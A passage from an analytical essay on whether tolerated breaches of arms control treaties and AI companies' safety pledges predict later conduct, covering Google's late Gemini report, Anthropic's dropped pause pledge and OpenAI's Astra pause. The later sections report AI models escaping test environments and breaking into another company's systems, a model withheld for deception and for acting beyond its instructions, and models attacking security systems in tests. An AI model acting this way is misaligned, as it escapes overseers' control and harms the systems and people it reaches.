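Roberts adds that states seldom make sacrifices to punish a violation that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's. Governments also need to believe the evidence before they will act. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins as weapons in Asia, but failed to convince many of its own friends, who became more sceptical of later American charges.

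So some of the difference between punished and unpunished violators that looks like an effect of tolerance may come from the violators' power. The leading AI developers may have some of the same protection from punishment if governments come to depend on their models, so an unpunished breach by one of them would be weak evidence of how a government would treat a smaller company.

### How far the hawks are right

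The hawkish writers are right that governments often see a violation clearly and do nothing effective about it, and that some violators notice. Hitler did, and North Korea probably did after 2006. Mark Schneider cites a bipartisan congressional commission's 2023 conclusion that Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement with the United States over the previous twenty years. That is a poor record, and it would have been foolish to ignore it.

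Koch and colleagues offer weaker evidence that tolerance causes escalation. They chose four cases in which a state had certainly cheated, and they acknowledge that this could make the sample look skewed. Such a sample can't show how often a tolerated breach doesn't lead to escalation. Their main finding also supports a different explanation, close to the incentives view. They conclude that the most important factor may be how much each side cares, and that in three of the four cases the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers did about stopping it.

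Their remaining case, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, shows the risk of punishing a suspected violation. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons soon after the war but did it in secret, blocked inspectors and gave false accounts. The United States and Britain took this behavior as a sign that it still had large stocks. They invaded in 2003 and found almost none. Iraq's small breaches, such as incomplete declarations, were real, but observers wrongly inferred a large one from them.

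Bill Schneider complains that the United States kept signing agreements with Moscow despite knowing about Soviet violations. Roberts, who is less hostile to arms control, counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined in the four decades after Iklé's article, despite serious violations in each decade. Schneider may be right that some of these agreements were unwise. That would mean governments trusted violators too readily, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that broken promises make later agreements impossible.

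### The cases compared

The table below compares these four cases with the earlier ones. Governments that deliberately broke a rule to get a weapon they valued highly generally kept going, whether others protested or cut off aid. Most other breaches ended or stayed about the same size. Iran's grew, but only after the United States left the agreement.

Hindsight affects some of these judgments. If Germany had remained a democracy, historians might now regard Krupp's "tractors" as a minor evasion. The table also includes very few prompt and serious penalties, so it can't show how much such penalties would have achieved.

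| Case | Deliberate? | Military value | Response | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament, from 1919 | Yes | Small at first, large in total | Threats of occupation, then mostly tolerance | Open rearmament in 1935, Rhineland in 1936 |
| Soviet biological weapons, from the early 1970s | Yes | Potentially large | Accusations | Program continued for years; Russia admitted it in 1992 |
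| North Korean nuclear program, from the 1980s | Yes | Large | Threats, then aid, then sanctions | Nuclear test in 2006 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile, from 2008 | Yes | Large | Complaints, then US withdrawal in 2019 | Deployed |
| Russia and New START, from 2023 | Yes | Uncertain | United States kept to the limits | Probably exceeded the limits; treaty expired in 2026 |
| Soviet SS-19 missile, 1975 | Yes, but probably legal | Large | Complaints, then a clearer definition | Missile kept |
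| Krasnoyarsk radar, found in 1983 | Yes | Disputed | Years of pressure, made a condition of START | Admitted and dismantled |
| Zapad-81 exercise notice, 1981 | Probably | Small | Public protest | Fuller notice in 1984, still no observers |
| Black Sea collisions, 1988 | Yes | Small | Talks on the law of passage | Settled in 1989 |
| Russian "snap" exercises, 2010s | Yes, through a loophole | Some | Complaints | Continued |
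| Late Soviet dismantling of launchers, 1976 | Unclear | Small | Complaint, and a hold on new submarines | Completed |
| Iran's excess heavy water, 2016 | Unclear | Very small | Complaints | Complied until 2019, then much larger breaches |
| Soviet tests near 150 kilotons, from 1976 | Probably no breach | Small | Accusations | New verification rules in 1990 |
| Leaks from underground tests, from 1965 | Mostly accidental | None | Mostly private complaints | More leaks, but no return to atmospheric tests |
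| Early Soviet breaches of the 1987 missile treaty | Mostly careless | Small | Complaints | All declared missiles destroyed |

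## How AI companies kept their early, low-cost pledges

Most of the early AI pledges were easy to keep, like the Cold War promises to announce military exercises. Even so, several companies published their safety reports late or not at all in 2025, and no government penalized them. Google has since released several more models, so its case is the closest thing in AI to a direct test of the license version.

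### The White House scores

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or pays outsiders to find flaws in them. They scored 16 companies on all 30, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest. The two scorers disagreed partly because the commitments are vague. One commitment, for example, mentions "protecting children" without saying what a company should do.

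Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in October 2025. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cutoff, scored 13%. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, averaging 17%, and best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. But the half of the companies that made no models for generating sound or images got most of the labelling points automatically.

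All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. We would expect this gap if companies' compliance depends on their incentives.

The study measures what companies disclose, not what they do, so an average of 52% doesn't mean that they broke half of their promises. Companies get full marks for practices they describe but neglect, and no credit for good practices they keep secret. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect.

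Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Disclosing compliance with that commitment is nearly the same as complying, so its 64% average is probably the closest the study comes to a true rate of compliance.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the pledges fitted the first group's business better. Six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on this kind of work. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, below the later group's average. A company's size and its place among the leading developers may therefore be more informative than whether it signed early.

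### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty signers had published something by March, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR tracks the rest on its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page.

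| Outcome by December 2025 | Signers |
|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

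The Seoul commitments required almost nothing new from some signers. Google's first framework is dated 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs. These companies resembled the countries that had lifted their currency restrictions before accepting Article VIII.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the signers more harshly. It checked whether each company had kept every commitment in the Seoul text and found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not.

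The list of companies that had published a framework had the same twelve names in December 2025 as in March. None of them withdrew its framework because Mistral or Zhipu had ignored the deadline, which is mild evidence against the idea that noncompliance spreads. But their example didn't lead any other company to publish one either.

### What the frameworks promise

A company can meet a deadline with a weak document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

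These industries took decades to develop their practices, so low scores were unsurprising. A fairer standard may be the best practices that AI companies already follow. A company that copied the best one on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write the third-placed framework. They disclose this and published their reasoning for every score.

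Vague wording accounts for much of the shortfall. In most frameworks, the company says it "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Almost any later action is consistent with such a promise, so keeping it is very weak evidence about the company.

Eight companies appear in both studies, and both rank them in a similar order (rank correlation of about 0.86). OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest in both, and Nvidia and Cohere lowest. So companies that documented their first promises well generally made more detailed ones the next time, as the signal version would predict. But both studies score documents, in some cases probably the same ones, and a company with a large policy staff will do well on both whether or not it is trustworthy.

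xAI is the clearest case of one lapse after another. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and then, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May, missed its own deadline for the final version. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (another name for a system card), even though the draft had promised to share evaluation results. The final framework came out in August. Stelling and colleagues found that it had replaced "would" with "may" throughout and dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

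Nobody penalized xAI for missing the deadline, so this sequence fits the license version. But it fits the signal version equally well, and there is no similar company that was penalized to compare xAI with.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Before 2025, Google had satisfied six of the seven White House indicators on reporting, more than OpenAI or Meta. Three months after the period those scores covered, it released its most capable model without a safety report.

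Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025. Google called the release "experimental", but within days it had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions. On 2 April it told reporters a report was coming. The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card once the model was ready for full launch.

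Google published the card 22 days after the release. It contained so little safety information that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. The tests showed significant improvements in areas such as hacking, but none that Google considered dangerous yet.

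Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three promises that Google appeared to break by releasing the model without the report. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on every major new model that went beyond the existing state of the art. Later that year it accepted a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies that also calls for public reporting. It made a similar pledge in Seoul.

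Google was also criticized over outside testing. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Security Institute, but for months it would not say whether the institute had examined this one. In August it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its public release. Under the Seoul text, companies are supposed to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", but they don't have to let governments test models before release. So the late test was probably not a breach, but Google's five months of silence about it is hard to reconcile with the text.

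The 60 lawmakers who wrote to Google that month asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and state which agencies and companies had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. That is technically arguable, because the AGORA copy of the Seoul commitments gives no deadline for reporting on a model. But a promise to report means almost nothing if the report can come at any time. Calling a model experimental is also a poor excuse when it is offered to everyone who uses Gemini.

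Google was probably rushing rather than hiding alarming results, since the tests it eventually published were fairly reassuring. Having the report ready on launch day might have meant delaying a leading product. That made a small promise much harder to keep when it came due, and Google's earlier good record was a poor guide to what it would do.

Other companies had similar lapses around the same time. OpenAI, which had the highest score on the White House commitments, released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's model card. It then published no report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. In April, Meta published a model card for Llama 4 that critics thought lacked detail. Anthropic, the only company with full marks for public reporting, was not among those that Fortune and TIME criticized for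 such lapses.

OpenAI's delay came first, so the other companies may have seen that it went unpunished and followed its example, as the spread version suggests. But they all also faced growing competition and a new US administration that had made clear it cared more about growth than about safety rules. As with the neighbouring countries that restricted payments in the same years, it is hard to tell whether the companies were copying one another or responding to the same circumstances.

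### Google's next releases

No government punished Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google concluded from this that it could ignore its reporting pledges, we would expect its reports on subsequent models to come later or be less detailed.

| Model | Release | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card after 22 days, test details after 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card the same month, and a separate safety report online on launch day |
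| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | Card dated February 2026, with only a summary of the tests for severe risks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected users only | Report of more than 90 pages in October |

Google passed the first big test, Gemini 3 Pro, by publishing the safety report by launch day. The Stack linked to the report in its article that day, while Google was still testing a more powerful, unreleased version called Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards did.

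Google did less about the complaint over outside testers. Mowshowitz was disappointed that it still didn't name the organizations that had tested Gemini 3. He thought the next report was worse, writing in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the tests its framework requires but gave hardly any details.

Google was more cautious in releasing Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the model from the public for the time being and giving it first to vetted specialists in cyber defence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October and has separate sections on independent testing for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and manipulation. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) set out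 Google's approach on 13 October, about two weeks after the first users got access. Whether the report was late depends on what counts as deployment, the same question that came up in 2025. Under the definition the lawmakers proposed, no report was due until the public could use the model.

Google's reporting mostly improved after a breach that governments had tolerated, the opposite of what the license version predicts. OpenAI's reporting also recovered, and the company published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day of the model's release in August 2025.

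There are reasons not to read too much into Google's punctuality with Gemini 3 Pro. Governments did not act on the earlier breach, but journalists and lawmakers criticized it, which may have worked as a mild penalty. By November 2025, European law had begun to require safety documents from the largest developers, and California had passed a law that would do so from January 2026, so Google had a new reason to publish on time. Gemini 3 Pro had also reached none of the danger levels in Google's framework, so Google had nothing embarrassing to publish.

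Google also weakened its framework in a new version published on 22 September 2025, less than four weeks after the lawmakers' letter. Stelling and colleagues found that the new version replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with one that referred only to a substantial acceleration. It also lets Google justify a release by arguing that the release adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. The Seoul commitments require companies to explain such changes, but the researchers found no clear justification for them.

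Google's revision was so long that it must have been under way before the letter, and it might have looked the same if Gemini 2.5 Pro's report had been on time. That makes it weak evidence that Google learned to publish its documents on time while promising less in them, as a defender of the license version could argue.

### What the breaches cost

Google launched what many considered the best model in the world several weeks sooner than it might have if it had waited for the report. The late report drew several weeks of bad press and an open letter. In Britain, Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He became the minister responsible for technology, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration.

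The companies that never published a framework got off even more lightly. Their main penalty was to have their names on METR's list.

Public criticism also fell unevenly. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was worried about other companies too but had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report, arguably a worse lapse than Google's, but the lawmakers did not target it in their letter. Companies therefore had reason to expect that the response to a late report would depend partly on where their offices are.

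## What AI companies did when keeping a promise became expensive

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both faced situations where keeping a promise meant holding back a model or stopping its training, which can let a rival take the lead. They responded differently, although they had scored almost the same on the White House commitments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a frontier safety framework. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and required stronger safeguards for the more dangerous ones. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes.

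*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy always had an exception, which later became broader. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival were about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That could easily happen in a close race, so the promise had become much easier to escape more than a year before Anthropic gave it up.

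Anthropic kept one moderately expensive part of the policy. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, meant mainly to stop people from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, it had to develop filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) describes the costs as reasonable but warns that they may not be at higher levels. On 24 February 2026, the company released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause.

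| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or release | No promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from hackers working for governments | Required at a higher danger level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | No such duty; a similar argument is recommended to the industry at a higher threshold |
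| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Loosely defined standards for later levels | Specific public goals that are not binding |

Anthropic also kept an officer to oversee compliance, an anonymous channel for staff complaints and a yearly outside check on its procedures. It added a promise to try to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. As the incentives view would predict, most of what it kept was cheap or already in place, and most of what it dropped or downgraded could have been very expensive.

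### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that Anthropic had more powerful models by the time the trials finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

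Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. According to Williams and Freund, he accepts that the move away from an implied promise to pause is the biggest change. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky argues that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely in advance and will regret some of them. He also thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely, and he would not want Anthropic to slow down merely because it could not prevent the theft of its model weights.

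Anthropic's argument about incentives is probably stronger. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. It might appear to keep its promise for years by judging each new model to be just below the threshold. By that argument, a company's safety reports could become less honest if the company itself enforces an expensive promise.

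Competition from rivals is a less convincing reason for the 2026 change, because Anthropic also had rivals in 2023. The difference in 2026 was that it thought it was closer to the levels where the promise would matter. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before it reached those levels, which is closer to leaving an arms control treaty than to cheating on one.

### Who had relied on the promise

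The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic had encouraged people to treat the promise as binding. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some also said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from government hackers. Habryka thinks these assurances made it more socially acceptable to work at a company building dangerous technology.

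For some critics this was the second disappointment. Ruben Bloom says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later did advance it, and the company's defenders began to point to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Mowshowitz concedes that the first assurance may never have been a strict promise. Still, anyone who trusted the policy less because Anthropic had departed from that assurance would have been right. This supports the signal version, although such warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight.

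The critics generally did not want Anthropic to keep the promise regardless of the consequences. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wanted the company held accountable for having made it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably, because Anthropic would otherwise have had to either fall behind its rivals or use its exit clause and argue, perhaps dishonestly, that its models added little risk. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

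### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic gave up business over a different commitment around the same time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract.

So Anthropic's retreat on pausing doesn't show that it gives way whenever a principle becomes expensive. But losing one customer is very different from losing a place among the leading developers, and many of Anthropic's staff and other customers may have admired the refusal. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for refusing, and he has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later.

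The limits also allowed a lot of military use. According to the institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company can't be sure that a customer is respecting its limits without seeing how the customer uses its model.

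### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI also added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly.

During testing in July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of another company's systems. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause included Astra, a model that had played no part in the incident.

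On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

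On 18 August, apparently after the two-week pause had ended, OpenAI described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays" and that monitoring its models took roughly another 20% of the computing power used to run them.

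The hold ended on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got the model first and that paying customers would follow within days, but that OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking features for a small group of testers.

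OpenAI paused for two weeks after the break-in, but its framework did not require the pause. The framework's threshold led to narrower restrictions on Astra. The framework did require stronger safeguards for a Critical model, during development and before release. OpenAI says it provided them, and it did not use its exit clause to avoid doing so.

The safeguards seem to have had some effect. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when instructed to develop exploits, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test and decided for itself when Astra was ready.

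The first announcement, on 7 August, may be better evidence of good faith than the pause. OpenAI had the same reason as Anthropic not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold that was expensive to cross, yet it made the announcement as soon as it concluded that it couldn't rule this out. However, calling a model dangerously good at hacking could also be a way to advertise it.

### The version that OpenAI withheld

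OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, Astra. The company confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

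OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes it as a major expected improvement, especially at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up something of value by cancelling it. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) for a newer Astra, which it also released. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer for a better Astra than if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out at the beginning of October.

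The cancellation is still more informative than the two-week pause in one respect. OpenAI needed to repair its security after the break-in whatever it had promised, but in September it could probably have released the model, described its faults in the system card and promised to fix them later.

### Similar records and different responses

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared the decisions OpenAI and Anthropic made under similar pressure in August 2026. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and models from both had gained unauthorized access to other systems during tests, though Anthropic's had not escaped and had only used internet access that staff gave them by mistake. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI disclosed its pause.

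The two companies' early records were nearly the same, so they can't explain the difference. The incidents might explain it, since a company whose models have just broken out has more to repair. OpenAI also still had a threshold for hacking in its framework, whereas Anthropic had removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category, in version 3.0. The current promise may therefore have had some influence, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

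Anthropic still exercised caution after dropping its promise. It judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, and released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public only in June 2026. The two companies' behavior differed less than the text of their policies might have suggested.

### Four weakened pledges

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. A panel of seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators without fixed weights. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs.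 Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

None of the 37 indicators measures pause pledges separately, so the finding is a judgment about the evidence, not a score. The institute also has strong views on the subject, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Companies get credit on one of its indicators for endorsing a 2025 statement, also organized by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

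The finding is mostly sound. Nobody disputes that Anthropic changed its policy, OpenAI's published framework includes the exit clause, and Google's September 2025 revision lets Google compare a model's risks with those of rivals' models. Meta's record is more mixed. The institute raised Meta's overall grade from D to D+, partly because the company had published a more detailed framework, but Meta, like Google, seems to have weakened its promises even as it disclosed more.

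Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat in version 3.0 of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but OpenAI and Google had already added exit clauses. The two companies may have copied the broader exit clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy, which came before theirs. But all three companies were competing with each other, so they may have reached the same conclusion independently.

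By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea of slowing or pausing development. The institute points out that their support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of them offered to go first. A few weeks later, after the institute had gathered its evidence, OpenAI unilaterally stopped some of its training.

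### The companies compared

The table compares what each company did with its early promises and what it did once more was at stake.

| Company | Early record | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% on the White House commitments; framework scored 33%; some late or missing reports | Added an exit clause; paused some training, delayed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | 80%; framework scored 34%; full marks for public reporting | Dropped its pause commitment; gave up a Pentagon contract; restricted Mythos |
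| Google DeepMind | 77% for Google; late report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weakened its pause pledge; gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users at first |
| Meta | Framework on time; thin report for Llama 4 | Weakened its pause pledge |
| xAI | Missed its own deadline; no model card for Grok 4 at release | Removed specific thresholds, including some that Grok 4 had already exceeded |
| Mistral | No framework | No pause pledge of its own to weaken |

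The three companies with the best early records were also the main examples of restraint in 2026. This is consistent with early compliance being a signal of later behavior, but these companies also had the most capable models, so they had more occasions to show restraint. A company a year behind the leaders is seldom the first to have a model that is dangerous to release.

All three also weakened their promises to pause. A good early record was therefore poor at predicting whether a company would keep a written promise once that became expensive. It may have been better at predicting whether the company would sometimes hold back when it saw a specific danger, but even that is doubtful, because OpenAI made the clearest sacrifices in August and September despite a weak early record. It had published several reports late or not at all, and earlier in 2026 a watchdog had accused it of releasing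 GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required.

xAI's record was poor early and late, as the signal version would predict. But when xAI removed its thresholds it was also trying to catch up with larger rivals, so the incentives view fits equally well. The companies that never made a pause pledge can't have broken one, and a simple count of broken promises would make them look more reliable than Anthropic.

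### Whether two weeks was a costly test

OpenAI certainly gave up more by pausing than by publishing a safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been delayed by some weeks, first by the pause and then by further safety work. Rivals were still training models, and investors were watching both companies.

But OpenAI would have given up much of this even without a promise. It could hardly continue as before after its own models had broken into another company, and a second incident might have brought lawsuits or new laws. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Nobody outside the company can measure how much OpenAI gave up to keep its commitments, because that requires knowing what it would have done anyway.

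OpenAI's two-week Astra pause was also very short compared with what a real pause commitment could require. If a company promised to stop until it could protect its models from the most capable governments, and RAND is right that this is not yet possible, the pause might last for years. A two-year pause would be about 50 times as long as OpenAI's, so the Astra pause is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept the longer one. It is best seen as a test of intermediate difficulty, and AI companies have faced very few of these.

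The small number of cases is a bigger obstacle. Suppose companies with good early records would keep an expensive promise 70% of the time if the signal version were right, and 30% of the time if the incentives view were right. If we count OpenAI as having kept such a promise and Anthropic as having dropped one, the chance of seeing one of each is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% under either view, so the two cases together would not favor either one. If both companies had kept their promises, that result would have been more than five times as likely under the signal version, at 49% compared with 9%.

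That calculation also depends on how the cases are counted. Someone impressed by the Pentagon refusal could count Anthropic as having held firm, and someone who thinks OpenAI was only repairing its security could leave out OpenAI's pause. An extended pause would be harder to dispute. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic makes one that significantly harms its own interests.

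## From unenforced AI pledges to laws and accords

Nobody enforced the AI pledges of 2023 and 2024, and several companies neglected them. Yet by the end of 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had laws requiring much of what the companies had promised, and California had taken OpenAI to court. If broken promises ruined later agreements, we would expect these governments to have weaker agreements or none. The US federal government had no comparable law and had asked the companies for another set of voluntary promises.

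### How the frameworks became binding

In Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. California made this a legal duty with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm O'Melveny's guide, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the strictest duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, review it every year, and summarize their risk assessment whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

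Companies must also follow the frameworks they publish and may not mislead the public about whether they do, as Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. But they write the frameworks themselves and can change them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

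Other states went further. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

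| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, adopt a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
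| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

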